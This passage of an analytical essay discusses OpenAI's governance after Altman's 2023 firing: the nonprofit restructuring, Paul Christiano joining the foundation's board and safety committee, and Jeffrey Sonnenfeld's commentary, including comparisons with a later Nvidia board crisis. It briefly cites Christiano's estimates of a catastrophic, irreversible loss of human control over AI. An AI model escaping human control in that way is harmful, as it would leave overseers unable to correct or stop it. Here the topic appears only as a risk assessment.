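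Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who belong to a coalition that has campaigned over the restructuring, explain these terms in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. They want regulators to make OpenAI state the risks explicitly before it sells shares to the public. They note that the company's articles do not define "safety and security decisions", and that California's attorney general approved the restructuring only on condition that the foundation continue to operate as a genuine nonprofit. The attorney general's office has told them it is still investigating OpenAI. A GeekWire opinion piece objects that no court reviewed the restructuring.

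The foundation would still need employees and investors to accept a dismissal, just as the nonprofit board needed them to in 2023. If OpenAI goes public, many ordinary shareholders will also stand to gain or lose money from such a decision.

The foundation has drawn on more than corporate experience. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on keeping AI systems under human control, joined its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads the committee, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

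In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and said that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining the board.

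Christiano's background is much closer to Toner's and Sutskever's than to Seligman's or Simo's. His appointment suggests that including safety specialists was not the old board's mistake. The evidence supports Sonnenfeld and Tian on the narrower point that the board had too few other members who knew how boards work.

### Sonnenfeld on OpenAI since 2023

Sonnenfeld seems not to have changed his mind about the old board, though his later writing on OpenAI has mostly been about other things. In *Dizzying deal delirium* (October 2025), he and his Yale colleague Stephen Henriques criticised the web of investments linking OpenAI with its suppliers. They pointed out that OpenAI had committed to buying $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, while expecting revenue of about $13 billion in 2025.

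They saw poor governance as one of three likely ways for the AI boom to end, and compared AI companies with the cryptocurrency exchanges of the early 2020s, which had uneven governance and little regulation. The article does not revisit the firing, but it is much more sceptical about OpenAI as a business than one might expect from a critic of the directors who fired Altman.

Sonnenfeld returned to the subject in November 2026, after a similar crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia. Jensen Huang, its founder and chief executive, resigned under pressure from the board, whose chair told staff that the directors had acted over personal conduct and a "lack of candor." While Huang was out of office, Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian (2026) opposed his return in *Why Jensen Huang Should Not Be Reinstated as Nvidia's CEO*. In *Nvidia's tutorial on genuine good governance* (2026), they blamed Huang's judgement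 and the "faulty character and faulty process" of board oversight. They ridiculed experts who proposed structural remedies, including Charles Elson, who had defended the authority of OpenAI's board in 2023.

Sonnenfeld and Tian had also blamed the directors at OpenAI. Toner and McCauley drew the opposite lesson from the same events, arguing in The Economist in 2024 that a company's self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", whoever its directors are.

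Nvidia's directors reinstated Huang twelve days after he left. In response, Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian (2026) compared his case with Altman's in *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"*. They began one passage by writing that some founders "have earned a second act", and mentioned Altman alongside Steve Jobs in it. They then wrote that departures over misconduct or dishonesty follow a very different pattern.

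The comparison is brief, and they do not say outright that Altman had earned his return. But OpenAI's directors had also fired him over candour, so classing him with Jobs assumes that their accusation was wrong or minor. The passage does not address Toner's account or Murati's testimony, which are both reasons to doubt that assumption.

The three authors also criticised Nvidia's directors for taking Huang back before their investigators had finished. OpenAI took Altman back at an even earlier stage, before it had hired any investigators.
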